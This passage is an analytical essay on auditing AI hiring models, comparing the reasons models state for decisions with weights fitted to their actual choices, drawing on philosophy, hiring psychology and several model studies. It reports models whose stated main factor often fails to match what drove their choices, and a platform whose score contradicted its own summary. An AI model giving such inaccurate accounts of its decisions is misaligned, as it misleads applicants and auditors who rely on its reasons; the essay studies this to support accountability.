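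Suppose the system ignores experience and accepts anyone with a test score of 5 or more. It rejects R, who scored 4, and gives "too little experience" as the reason. It accepts B, who scored 6. The defender says B's test score made up for B's short experience.

B's score is real, B earned it beforehand, and it explains the acceptance. For every other inexperienced applicant who gets in, the defender will also be able to name a real, earlier strength that explains the acceptance. But the stated reason, lack of experience, played no part in the decisions, because no amount of experience would have helped R. B's score got B the job, but it didn't offset B's lack of experience, which never counted against B.

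An auditor who checks only the exceptions will not discover whether experience made a difference, because every exception is by definition someone with little experience. The auditor also has to look at applicants with a lot of experience. An applicant with 9 years and a test score of 4 would fail too, perhaps with "weak test results" as the stated reason. Each rationale would look normal on its own, but together the cases would suggest that experience made no difference.

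The named strength may also have played no part in the decision. Almost any résumé that a model accepts will contain something that a sympathetic reader could call a strength. If the model accepted B because of B's surname, the defender could still point to B's real and independently recorded test score. Pietroski and Rey would reject this defence, because the score did not explain the acceptance. But they take the notion of explanation for granted, as Earman and Roberts note, and the two sides in a dispute about B disagree about what explains the acceptance.

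So nobody can test the defence of B's acceptance until the defender names the offsetting strength. Even if that strength is real, the rationale given to R may still be unfaithful.

Earman and Roberts think the obvious repair is to require that F be relevant to G. They doubt this helps, because philosophers understand that kind of relevance through the idea of a law, which is what they were trying to explain. An auditor has an easier task, since rerunning R's file with more experience requires no theory of laws.

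Some philosophers think unlisted exceptions are less damaging. Harold Kincaid suggested that such a law can be supported by showing that its predictions improve as conditions approach the ideal. In a screening system, verdicts should follow experience more closely when applicants resemble R in other respects. Earman and Roberts reply that this works only if one knows which conditions matter, and anyone who knows that can write them into the law. Hüttemann argues in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics* (2014) that physicists need not list disturbing factors, because they have methods for dealing with them. An operator relying on this argument would need comparable methods, such as an agreed way to work out how much a strong reference adds to an application.

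In *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, Glymour argues that at least some of these claims can be verified or refuted "in the limit", which means roughly that a suitable method would eventually settle on the right answer as evidence accumulated, though perhaps without any sign that it had. That may be good enough for science, which can keep gathering evidence indefinitely, but R has limited time to decide whether to appeal.

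### Reasons that change direction

So far, the defender has accepted that experience counts in an applicant's favour and has argued only about how much. The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy takes a more radical position, holism about reasons, which holds that a consideration that favours an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason either way, depending on the situation.

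The view differs from ordinary weighing. W. D. Ross held in 1930 that some considerations, such as gratitude, always count the same way, though others may outweigh them. Dancy denies that their contributions are constant. But even Ross's account gives a decision-maker a good deal of freedom. Dancy notes in his encyclopedia entry, *Moral Particularism*, that principles of this type specify each contribution separately, but not how to add them up. Some people try to rank the principles, and others leave the total to judgment. The holistic defence of B therefore needs only Ross's account.

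This is plausible in hiring. Four years in one post may count for a candidate whose responsibilities grew each year and against one who did the same tasks throughout. A single weight for "years of experience" would miss the difference. If Dancy is right, the defender can also avoid the algebraic contradiction between A, B and R, which depends on experience having the same positive weight for everyone. Dancy's view is the best philosophical case for refusing to reduce a file to a formula, because it explains why an honest and careful judge might have no fixed weights to report.

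But holism about reasons claims only that, for any consideration, there could be a case in which it counts differently. Some considerations may in fact count the same way every time, so holism does not show that experience counted in opposite directions for R and A. According to the encyclopedia, holists also agree that specific elements of the context typically explain such a change. A defender who invokes Dancy should therefore be able to name the element, such as R's lack of advancement. An auditor can then check whether it is in R's file and how the model treated other people who had it.

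Dancy also accepts a limit on how far verdicts can vary. *Naturalism and Normativity* quotes him as holding that any object exactly similar to another in natural respects must share its moral properties, a principle philosophers call supervenience. Strandberg's *Particularism and Supervenience* gives the version Dancy discusses, in which two things that share all their non-moral properties must also share their moral ones. If the same holds for deserving a job, two identical files can't deserve different verdicts.

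Taken literally, this requirement is very weak, because any difference satisfies it, including a different surname. But Dancy does not think that every property of a thing helps to make it right or wrong, and most differences between two files have no bearing on who should get the job. Combining supervenience with the holists' point about context gives a stronger requirement. Two applicants may get different verdicts only if they differ in something that counts as a reason, or in something that affects what another reason counts for. The score gap that Roy and colleagues found between two résumés with different surnames and identical qualifications fails this requirement, unless someone can explain how a surname changes the value of a degree.

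Dancy's position is therefore a reason to hesitate before fixing the weights in advance, since the right weights may vary from file to file in ways that nobody can list, but it doesn't justify withholding the strengths that offset B's short experience. Although holists deny that a complete set of principles underlies good judgments, they don't deny that each judgment has reasons, or that the person who made it can state them.

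Even the objection to fixed weights is weaker than it looks. The encyclopedia distinguishes principles that explain why an action is right from principles that guide people who have to act. It compares them to principles for the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" explains what success is but is useless as advice, and "have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice. An operator could agree with Dancy that no formula captures what makes someone the best applicant, and still register weights as a guide, accepting some mistakes that an ideal judge would avoid. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well actual judges do without a guide, and especially on whether they choose their criteria before or after they know which applicant they prefer.

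## Experiments on people who choose their criteria before or after seeing the candidates

A person who already favours one applicant can defend that choice without inventing any strengths, by deciding that the job requires whatever that applicant is good at. Psychologists have studied this in hiring experiments and tested whether people stop when they must choose their criteria before seeing the applicants. The participants were people, so the results suggest what to look for in a language model but don't show how one behaves.

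### Redefining what the job requires

Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005) reports three studies in which people evaluated men and women for jobs that fit a gender stereotype. In the first, participants evaluated an applicant for police chief who was named either Michael or Michelle and was either "streetwise" or "educated". The streetwise applicant was tough and had worked in rough neighbourhoods, but had little formal education. The educated applicant had schooling and administrative skills, but less experience on the street. Participants also rated how important various qualities were for success in the job.

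Participants saw the same strengths and weaknesses in Michael and Michelle when the descriptions matched, and did not think Michael tougher. But their view of what a police chief needs changed with the applicant's sex. They rated education as more important when the educated applicant was a man than when the educated applicant was a woman. In a second study, the job was professor of women's studies, and participants changed their criteria in favour of women.

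Participants who adjusted the criteria in the man's favour tended to rate themselves as more objective. In a 2007 follow-up, Uhlmann and Cohen led some participants to think of themselves as objective before judging the applicants, and those participants relied more on their sexist beliefs.

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found a similar pattern when people chose between two candidates. They asked male students to pick a manager for a construction company from one candidate with more education and another with more experience. About three-quarters of the students chose the better-educated candidate when the files gave no gender or when that candidate was a man, but fewer than half did when that candidate was a woman. The students were also more likely to cite education as the deciding factor when the man had more of it. In other experiments in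 the series, on race and college admissions, some participants favoured Black applicants and likewise gave more weight to whatever those applicants were best at.

These results suggest that naming the offsetting strength may not be enough. The students named a real strength that was in the file before they chose. If B's defender cites B's test score, R can check that the score exists, but not whether the defender would have cared about test scores if R had been the one with the 6.

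### Why no single justification looks wrong

Suppose one participant reads about the educated man and rates the importance of education 8 out of 10, while another reads about the educated woman and rates it 6. Both ratings are defensible, since sensible people disagree about how much schooling a police chief needs. An interviewer who questioned either participant would hear a coherent argument and find nothing in the file to contradict it.

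The experimenters can detect the bias because they assigned the versions at random. If the group that read about the man gives education a higher average rating, the difference must be due to either the applicant's gender or chance. Even if chance is ruled out, the experimenters know only that the group was biased, because the participant who wrote 8 might have written 8 for the woman too.

The algebraic test that found the contradiction between A, B and R would not help here, because it needs several verdicts from one decision-maker. Each participant in the police chief study judged one applicant, and some set of positive weights will fit any single verdict. Similarly, a recruiter who fills one post a year can change the weights each year without anyone noticing.

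R therefore needs a comparison between the verdict on a file and the verdict the same decision-maker would have given if the strengths had belonged to someone else. Ordinary hiring records don't contain this comparison. A human recruiter can't judge the same file twice without remembering it, but an auditor can give a language model the same file with a different name as often as necessary, so this kind of bias is easier to look for in a model.

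### Committing first, and a failed replication

In their third study, Uhlmann and Cohen had some participants commit to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared. As expected, the criteria stopped favouring men, because participants could hardly tailor them to a gender they did not know. But the participants also did not find another way to favour the man, which is more informative because they could have decided that Michael seemed more capable, or ignored the criteria they had just endorsed. Uhlmann and Cohen concluded that the shifting criteria were a cause of the discrimination and not just an excuse for it afterwards.

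This is the most direct evidence from people that fixing criteria in advance helps, but the experiment was small, and a later attempt to repeat the basic effect failed. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) combined materials from the first police chief study and the 2007 follow-up in a much more powerful experiment. Uhlmann was on the team, so the group was not trying to discredit the original work.

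Male evaluators, who had discriminated most in the original studies, now slightly preferred the woman. The team measured preference as the average evaluation of the men minus that of the women, divided by the spread of the evaluations, so a positive number means a preference for men. The result was −0.128 for male evaluators and close to zero (0.018) for female evaluators. Researchers the team had asked to forecast the results expected 0.357 and 0.110. Of 194 forecasters, 184 predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women.

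The applicant's gender also had no overall effect on the hiring criteria. However, participants who saw themselves as highly objective tended to choose criteria that favoured the woman, the opposite of the original finding. Tierney and colleagues think that many participants had learned what such experiments are about and wanted to avoid appearing sexist. That would explain why people who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour the woman, and why the preference appeared among men, who are more likely than women to say they fear appearing sexist.

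The failure is strong evidence against the claim that people evaluating a police chief today will adjust the criteria to favour men. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that criteria follow preferences, because most participants may not have shared the preference that drove the original effect, or may have hidden it. That idea would even predict the reversal among participants who described themselves as objective, if they preferred the woman. But an unexpected result in one subgroup is weak evidence, and if results in either direction count as support for the theory, it begins to look hard to refute in the same way as the holistic defence.

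The replication did not include the commitment condition, so it did not test the result that matters most for pre-registered weights. A new test would need a setting in which people reliably discriminate when they haven't committed to criteria in advance, since otherwise there would be no discrimination for commitment to remove.

Charles Ebersole's 2019 research, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed, comes closer to such a setting, although it concerns scientific evidence rather than job applicants. Parents and people who expected to become parents read about two studies comparing home care with day care for children. One study assigned children to a type of care at random, and the other compared statistically matched groups. Some participants said which method they considered more valid before learning the results, and others judged the methods afterwards.

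Participants who had not committed rejected the method and findings of a study that contradicted their beliefs about child care, but those who had committed did not show this bias. The sample was large, and Ebersole had preregistered his prediction about commitment.

The same data also suggest that people can bend a standard without wishful thinking. An earlier experiment had found that parents who believed in home care but planned to use day care favoured whichever method made day care look harmless, as they hoped it was. In Ebersole's larger sample, such parents instead favoured the method that supported their belief in home care. A recruiter who sincerely expects B to be excellent could make the same mistake. Asking the recruiter to be honest would not prevent it, but settling the criteria first might.

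### Whether people know their own weights

An operator that wants to register weights can get them from the people who have been making the decisions. Those people can say how much importance they give each factor (stated weights), or the importance of each factor can be estimated statistically from many of their decisions (fitted weights). To compare the two, researchers typically ask someone to judge a long series of cases described by the same few factors, and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce the judgments. They then ask the person to divide 100 points among the factors by how much each one mattered.

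The two sets of numbers often differ. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early research in 1971 and found that people repeatedly overestimated how much they relied on minor factors and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. For example, a recruiter might claim to balance seven considerations when two of them account for most of the verdicts. Slovic and two colleagues also studied stockbrokers and found that those with more experience tended to have less insight into their own weights.

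In later studies, published in 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty showed participants a set of weighting policies, estimated from different people's judgments, and asked them to pick out their own. Many could do it, even though the weights they had stated themselves were not very accurate. This suggests that people know more about how they decide than they can express in numbers. Part of the mismatch between stated and estimated weights may also come from the statistics. If applicants with more experience usually have better references too, regression cannot cleanly separate the two effects, and the estimated weights will be unreliable.

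So a recruiter can sincerely give an inaccurate account of a past decision. Pre-registered weights avoid much of this difficulty because they don't have to describe how anyone decided in the past. An operator can specify that experience will count for 1 and the test for 2 from now on, whether or not its recruiters ever followed such a rule. An auditor can then compare later decisions with the weights, without relying on anyone's self-knowledge. Whether a language model's stated weights match its decisions any better than a person's do is a separate empirical question.

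### Rubrics in faculty hiring

Many US universities require search committees hiring academic staff to use a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for scoring each candidate on each one. This is a partial form of pre-registration. Culpepper, White-Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Do Rubrics Live up to Their Promise?*, followed five committees at four universities throughout their searches, observing 64 meetings and job talks. They found that rubrics helped when committees agreed on what the criteria meant, but that committees also used them in ways that seemed to let bias back in.

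The committees differed in how far the scores bound them. The researchers changed the names of the subfields to protect confidentiality.

| Committee | Maximum score | What the committee did with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Microbiology | 60 | Drew up the shortlist from the total scores |
| Chemical engineering | 20 | Discussed everyone with 14 or more, or with a 5 in any of four areas |
| Environmental engineering | 18 | Invited the top scorers who most excited members to final interviews, and other high scorers to screening interviews |
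| Developmental psychology | 5 (average) | Looked closely at averages of 3.5 or more, and at all minority candidates whatever their score |
| Plant biology | 60 | Let scores inform each member's personal top five, and interviewed candidates who made several lists |

A committee can provide for unusual candidates without giving up a fixed rule, as the chemical engineers did. A researcher with a 5 in one area and a 1 in each of the others would have only 8 points, but the committee would still discuss that person, and anyone could check whether it had. The environmental engineers left much more room for discretion. Their rubric gave up to 2 points for "promise" and 1 for "other", and they also considered how excited they were about a candidate. The point for "other" resembles a free term with a cap, but there was no limit on how much their excitement could count.

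Fixed numbers did little good when a committee had not agreed on what it was scoring. The chemical engineers' rubric included fit with the department's research. Some members thought a candidate fitted poorly because nobody in the department did that kind of work, while others marked candidates down because the department already had an expert in the area. A member can justify almost any score when a criterion can count against candidates both for being different and for being similar. The microbiologists had a criterion for scholarly potential but no examples or thresholds, and one member gave a high score to a candidate with 20 publications while another gave a low one. An environmental engineer said, apparently half in jest, that they had given everyone zero for service.

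Committees did better when they worked out the scoring together. The chair of the chemical engineering search had members score several sample applicants and compare scores. They agreed, for instance, that one recent first-author paper earned at least a 3 for productivity. The plant biologists defined "recent" and "grant activity" before applying them. When a member later complained that a candidate had not won large grants, colleagues pointed out that research in the candidate's area did not need them, and the committee returned to its written criterion.

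Written scores also exposed at least one case of favouritism. An environmental engineer scored a candidate's research far higher than the rest of the committee did. When asked why, the engineer admitted deliberately raising the score because the candidate's research was similar to the engineer's own. The candidate did not advance. If the committee had only exchanged overall impressions, the engineer could have called the candidate outstanding, and the others might not have known what to question.

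Culpepper and colleagues could not measure how much bias the rubrics removed, because they had no comparison group of committees without rubrics and did not know the applicants' actual race or gender. Blair-Loy and colleagues (2022) compared hiring in one engineering department before and after it introduced a rubric, and found that it hired more women afterwards. But other changes in the department over that time may also have affected hiring, and evaluators still showed gender bias by scoring women lower on research productivity and impact. Women's higher scores for contributions to diversity offset these lower scores, but adding up the scores correctly could not remove the bias in them.

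Rivera and Tilcsik (2019) found a smaller gap between ratings of male and female university teachers on a six-point scale than on a ten-point one, and suggested that the longer scale was more likely to evoke stereotypes about brilliance. A criterion can also build in an existing disadvantage. If minority researchers receive fewer federal grants, a committee that counts grants accurately will still score them lower. Registering the weights lets others see and challenge the choice to count grants, but doesn't make that choice fair.

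### What fixed weights cost

The main objection to fixed weights follows from Dancy's point that the right weights may vary from candidate to candidate. If experienced judges are good at seeing how the weights should vary, then requiring them to follow a formula should produce worse hires.

Research comparing holistic judgment with formulas has mostly found that formulas predict better. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) pooled 17 studies that compared the two methods at predicting how applicants would later perform. The comparison was about how to combine information, not which information to collect. For job performance, the formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, and holistic judgments had a correlation of 0.28. (A correlation of 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect.) Holistic judgment did worse even when the judges were experts who knew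 the job and the organisation. It also did worse at predicting students' grades.

Suppose that predictions and performance both follow a bell curve, and someone draws two applicants at random and picks the one with the higher rating. At the formula's correlation of 0.44, the chosen applicant is the better performer about 65% of the time, compared with about 59% at a correlation of 0.28. The formula is clearly better, but it is still wrong about one pair in three, so a rejected applicant who says that it overlooked something may well be right.

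Two things limit what an operator can conclude from these figures. Researchers can estimate a formula's weights from earlier applicants' performance, but an operator that makes up its weights at a meeting may not match that accuracy. Kuncel and colleagues also compared formulas with people. A language model that processes a whole résumé might combine the facts better or worse than a recruiter does, and only a study of models could show which. Still, the findings weaken the case for holistic judgment by people. Its defenders can't assume that greater accuracy makes up for the loss of accountability, because flexibility seems to reduce accuracy too, on average.

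### Recording the exceptions

A formula can be more accurate than experts on average without being the better guide in every case. The psychologist Paul Meehl, a leading advocate of formulas over expert judgment, gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose an equation predicts, with a probability of 0.9, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be unreasonable to keep relying on the equation, which has no term for broken legs and could not have been expected to include one.

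A hiring equivalent might be an applicant for a driving job who has an excellent score but has just lost their licence. This is a strong reason to override the score because the fact is easy to verify, its effect is close to certain, and it is too rare for anyone to have given it a weight. "B seemed unusually motivated" is a weaker reason because recruiters often have that impression, they cannot easily verify it, and it is only loosely connected to performance.

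People given the power to override a recommendation tend to use it too often. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs and allowed managers to depart from its recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overrode the test more often made worse hires on average. If their exceptions had mostly reflected information the test didn't capture, their hires should have been better.

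An operator can allow for "broken legs", rare facts that the formula leaves out, without bringing back the holistic defence, provided it records each override under a rule adopted beforehand. Under the registered weights of 1 for experience and 2 for the test, A had 8 points and needed 13, but the model accepted A. If the operator says this was an override, there should be a dated entry that gives A's score, the formula's verdict and the fact that justified departing from it. An entry written after R complains is weak evidence, because by then the operator knows which exception it has to explain.

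The fact should be one that somebody else can verify, that existed before the decision, and that lies outside the scored factors. A's 6 years of experience already earned 6 points, so citing them again as an exceptional strength would change the weight on experience for one person. To guard against a preference for the applicant, whoever approves the override could see the fact without the name or the rest of the file, and say whether it would justify an exception for anyone who had it.

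Every override should then bind the operator in later cases. If A got in because of a rare professional certificate, the next applicant with that certificate and 8 points should get in too, and the operator should check its earlier rejections for others who had it. If many did, the certificate is an ordinary factor that the operator forgot to include, not a broken leg, and it needs a registered weight.

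The rule should also require the operator to report how often it makes exceptions. Two overrides in 200 decisions are compatible with a claim that the weights decide who gets the job, but 60 are not, however good each explanation sounds. The operator can check whether its exceptions were wise by comparing how people accepted through overrides perform with how people who got in on points perform. It can't check an override that rejects someone with enough points this way, because that person never does the job, so it should demand a fact as clear as the lost licence before making one.

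## Comparing a model's stated weights with its decisions

An experimenter can measure how a language model weighs experience against a test score much more easily than how a human recruiter does, because the model can judge thousands of applicant files without tiring and the experimenter can write every file. The experimenter can then check whether the model's account of its weighting is correct.

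### Fitting weights to a model's choices

The auditor chooses a few factors, such as experience and good references, and generates files in which each factor varies independently. In real applications these factors often go together, which makes their effects harder to separate. The auditor then collects the model's decisions, preferably several for each file, and finds the weights that best reproduce them. Because the weights can also fit chance patterns in one batch, the auditor tests them by predicting the model's decisions on new files. Finally, the auditor asks the model what mattered and compares its answer with the fitted weights.

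If the files contain only the listed factors, nobody can use the holistic defence that B had a strength elsewhere in the file. The free term in the scoring formula may still cover chance, the order of presentation or special effects of particular combinations, but not an unstated strength.

Freedman and Toni applied this method to choices between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four factors, rated low, medium or high. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They generated 400 pairs of options for fitting and 100 for testing, and kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one factor, so every choice involved a trade-off. Each pair came in four versions, with the factors and options in different orders, and the model answered each version three times.

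They then fitted an equation for the probability $p$ that the model picks option A:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1d_1 + w_2d_2 + w_3d_3 + w_4d_4$$

Each $d$ is A's lead over B on one factor, from −2 to 2 levels, and each $w$ is the fitted weight of that factor. The constant $b$ captures any general lean towards the option labelled A. Suppose A leads by two levels on safety and one on adherence but trails by one on efficacy, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. Safety adds 1.0 to the total, adherence adds 0.3, and efficacy subtracts 0.8. If $b$ is 0, the total is 0.5, so the model should pick A about 62% of the time. The driver of a choice is the factor that contributes most to it, which here is safety, even though efficacy has the largest weight.

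Freedman and Toni tested four small models from 2025 (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each with and without extended reasoning. They asked each model for a choice and the single most important factor. On the new pairs, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, while equal weights for all four factors predicted 69.2%. But the factor the model named matched the fitted driver only 61.0% of the time. The rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software without extended reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy with extended reasoning.

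The models did not name factors arbitrarily. When Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant factor, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named that factor in at most 0.3% of answers.

Asking in a different way made little difference. In a fresh session, the same model scored how decisive each factor was, from 0 to 1, and its top-scoring factor matched the driver 61.3% of the time. The choices implied by these scores were more stable across repeats, agreeing 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the model's direct choices. An operator who asks for a reason twice and gets the same answer has therefore learned little about whether the answer is correct.

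### The fifth that the weights did not predict

Freedman and Toni found no sign that large interactions between factors explain the fifth of the choices that the simple weights failed to predict. A defender might attribute those choices to holistic judgment, in which safety could matter more when efficacy is low, as Dancy's view would allow. Fixed weights would miss such an interaction, so Freedman and Toni fitted an alternative that treats each combination of differences as a separate case and can represent any interaction. It predicted 80.6% of the choices, hardly more than the simple weights did. It may have missed small interactions, because it had few examples of each combination and relied on an additive prediction where examples were scarce.

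Inconsistency probably explains much more. Two runs on the same pair ended in the same choice only 73% of the time. Someone who knows only the factor levels has to make the same prediction for every run of a given pair, so their predictions can be right at most about 84% of the time on average. (The fitted equation could do slightly better by using a lean towards option A.) The weights were therefore already close to the limit, and most of what they missed was variation that nobody could have predicted from the options' merits.

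### Whether the fitted weights are a fair standard

A mismatch between the factor the model names and the fitted driver counts against the model only if the driver is right. Some mismatches occur because the driver is defined for the 61% figure as the factor that most supports the option the weights predict. In about a fifth of cases the model chose the other option, and a reason it cited for that choice would almost never match the driver.

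Freedman and Toni also made a fairer comparison, using the factor that most supports the option the model actually chose. The model named something other than this factor 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two leading factors were closest, and 11% of the time in the quarter where the leader was clearest. The mismatches in the clearest quarter are harder to excuse, but many others are forgivable because the leading factors were nearly tied. If experience contributed 1.0 to a verdict and the test contributed 0.95, for example, a rationale that cites the test is not seriously misleading.

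However, a model could match the driver fairly often by naming any factor on which its chosen option was ahead. With four factors and frequent ties, that option is often better on only one or two of them. The 25% expected from blind guessing among four factors is therefore too low a baseline for the 61%.

There is also some direct evidence that the fitted drivers mattered. In 314 cases where the model named a main factor other than the fitted driver, Freedman and Toni removed one factor from both options and asked again. Removing the fitted driver changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the factor the model had named. Some choices would have changed anyway because they varied between runs, but that doesn't explain the gap. When the fitted weights and the model's stated main factor conflict, the weights seem to better indicate what influenced the choice.

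Reasons written in free text show similar gaps. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares how often models mention each feature of a hotel with how much it affects their choices. The two rankings of features correlated at between 0.59 and 0.85, depending on the model, so the explanations were broadly informative. However, a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the measured influence but appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. One model cited brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2.0% of the influence across the models.

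Both gaps would matter in hiring. Brand resembles experience in the earlier example, which a system cites but does not use. An applicant's place in a list is not a strength, yet it could decide a close case without appearing in any rationale.

### Asking for the weights themselves

An operator that wants to register weights needs numbers, not just the name of one factor. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can supply them. A model might infer its weights from common sense, since most people like high ceilings and quiet streets, so they gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that nobody could guess.

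The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. They gave each character random weights for five factors, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. The models' answers on new choices confirmed that they had largely learned the preferences.

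In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each factor. The reported and fitted weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 on the other half.

The original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, gave reports that were almost unrelated to the retrained models' weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. Plunkett and colleagues made this comparison to rule out the possibility that common sense was enough to guess the weights. It doesn't show that ordinary models know nothing about how they decide, because the weights were not their own.

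A third experiment is a better guide to an ordinary screening model because it used 100 new characters, for whom the models had to fall back on preferences they already had. Their reports correlated with the fitted weights at 0.46 and 0.40, and at 0.71 and 0.70 after training in accurate reporting. Common sense may have raised these correlations, since it could have shaped both the choices and the reports.

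These are old models, and the improvement from training is encouraging. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80. But even a correlation of 0.75 leaves over 40% of the variation in the weights unexplained, and modest errors could change whether R ranks ahead of B. If experience and the test really count equally, R has 8 points and B has 7. If the model reports that the test counts double, R has 12 and B has 13, so the report would justify putting B ahead when the true weights favour R. An operator also has little need for the model's report if it can fit the weights to the model's decisions, as the researchers did to check the reports' accuracy.

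### Fitted weights in a hiring study

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, applied the fitting method to hiring. They generated 10,800 profiles of software developers, covering every combination of the factors they chose, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that the platform used, rated each freelancer's chance of getting the project on a 10-point scale. The projects asked for 5 years of experience, and the freelancers had 1, 5 or 9.

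The fitted weights show how much the average score changed when a profile departed from an ideal one in a single respect.

| Departure from the ideal profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project asks for | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on-site | −0.5 |
| Skills close to those required | −0.3 |
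| More experience than the project asks for | +0.07 |

With weights like these, an experienced freelancer with no reputation and the wrong skills would lose about 1.9 points, less than the 2.25 points that an otherwise ideal freelancer would lose for having only 1 year of experience. A holistic defence of the model's preference for the inexperienced freelancer would therefore normally have to claim that the experienced one had a third weakness, such as an unwillingness to work on-site.

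The sum of the fitted effects explained 90% of the variation in scores. A more flexible method that allows for interactions explained 93%, so there was again little sign that the model combined the factors in complicated ways. The scores varied by about 1.3 points around their average, so the unexplained part was typically about 0.4 points. That could easily change the outcome for someone near a cut-off, but it is far too small to offset a lack of experience.

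Going from 1 to 5 years of experience added 2.25 points, while going from 5 to 9 years added almost nothing. An operator that registered a fixed number of points per year would therefore misdescribe this system badly, but it could register a separate number of points for each range.

The weights also changed with the applicant's name. On average, names made no significant difference to developers' scores. But the penalty for lacking experience was about 3% smaller for men with Arabic names than for men with European names, and the penalty for lacking reputation was about 6% larger. These differences are small, but they mean that the same strength offset slightly different amounts of weakness depending on the name, which no defender of holistic judgment would want to endorse.

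Changing the task had a larger effect. When the model ranked three profiles, skills became by far the most important factor, experience and reputation counted for much less, and names and education counted for more. Weights fitted to one task therefore may not describe the same model on another, so an operator that registers weights for scoring can't rely on them if it later uses the model for ranking.

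The model also wrote a justification of up to two sentences for each score. Hoffmann and colleagues quoted some of these to help interpret the weights, but did not test systematically whether the justifications cite the factors that mattered. They prompted the model to give the score before the justification, so the justification could not have influenced the score.

### Ways to register a model's weights

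Commercial practice appears to be far from registration. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International sent test applications through two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. Neither platform publicly disclosed how its AI weighed an applicant's qualifications. Both wrote summaries of how well a candidate matched the job, but neither explained how it got from the CV to the score. Talenteria gave one candidate 7 out of 10 while noting in its summary that the candidate had less than 3 years of relevant experience, below a 7-year threshold.

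Identical CVs for the same legal post also received scores from 5.5 to 7.23 on Talenteria. With a spread like that, the same person could pass or fail the cut-off of 6 that Privacy International later set for the post. Talenteria replied that it had since updated its models and scoring, so its current product may behave differently.

An operator could ask its model for its weights and register the answer. Many of the model's later verdicts would probably contradict the registered weights, given the evidence from Freedman and Toni and from Plunkett and colleagues.

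The operator could instead fit weights to the model's decisions and register them as a prediction, a commitment that later verdicts could refute. But if the weights predict only about 80% of verdicts, the operator has to allow for about 40 exceptions in every 200 decisions. R couldn't tell whether a surprising rejection broke the commitment or was one of these exceptions. Registration would then help an auditor with many files much more than it would help R.

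The operator might try to remove the exceptions by writing the criteria into the prompt. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works when models choose the better of two chatbot answers, a different task from comparing applicants. The researchers asked 21 models to choose the better answer overall in about 50,000 pairs. They also asked separately which answer in each pair had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity or correctness. They then fitted weights that predicted a model's overall choices from its judgments of the qualities.

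Each model's priorities were stable. Weights fitted on separate halves of the data agreed closely, with reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986. But the weights of different models had an average correlation of only 0.609. When two models agreed on every quality that both had judged clearly, and there were at least 20 such qualities, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. If hiring works similarly, two employers' models could agree about all of R's and B's qualifications but disagree about which candidate to hire. An operator that changes its model would also have to fit and register the weights again.

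Cao and colleagues then compared two ways of bringing four of the models closer to outside standards, many of which came from human preferences. One method put a rubric of six criteria in the prompt. The other took the model's separate judgments on those criteria, unchanged, and combined them outside the model with new weights. Agreement with the standard was better under the second method for three models and almost the same for the fourth.

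The rubric usually improved the choices too, but it did not directly control the weights. One model's choices improved while its fitted weights moved slightly further from the target. For all four models, the model's separate judgments of the qualities predicted its overall choices less well once the prompt contained the rubric. This kind of rubric names the criteria and leaves the model to decide how much each one matters. A prompt could also state the weights as numbers, but the experiment does not show whether a model would follow them. An operator who tried this would still have to fit weights to the verdicts to find out.

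If ordinary software multiplies the scores by the registered weights and adds them up, every verdict has to match the formula, and R can check the arithmetic for a single case. The rationale can come from the same calculation, so "too little experience" would mean that R lost a specific number of points for experience.

Reweighting is less flexible than training the model itself. When Cao and colleagues had a large number of examples, fine-tuning that updated relatively few of the model's parameters matched the outside standard better than reweighting did for three of the four models. They suggest that one fixed set of weights may miss trade-offs that vary from case to case, which is a practical version of Dancy's point. For the largest Qwen model they fine-tuned this way, the difference was small, with 75.7% agreement after fine-tuning and 74.3% after reweighting. Many operators might accept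 slightly lower agreement to get verdicts they can explain.

### Whether the overall impression leaks into the scores

Fixing the weights outside the model doesn't prevent the free term from returning through the scores. If the model forms a good impression of B, it may give B's references a 5 and R's very similar references a 3. Psychologists call this tendency the halo effect and have documented it in human raters for over a century.

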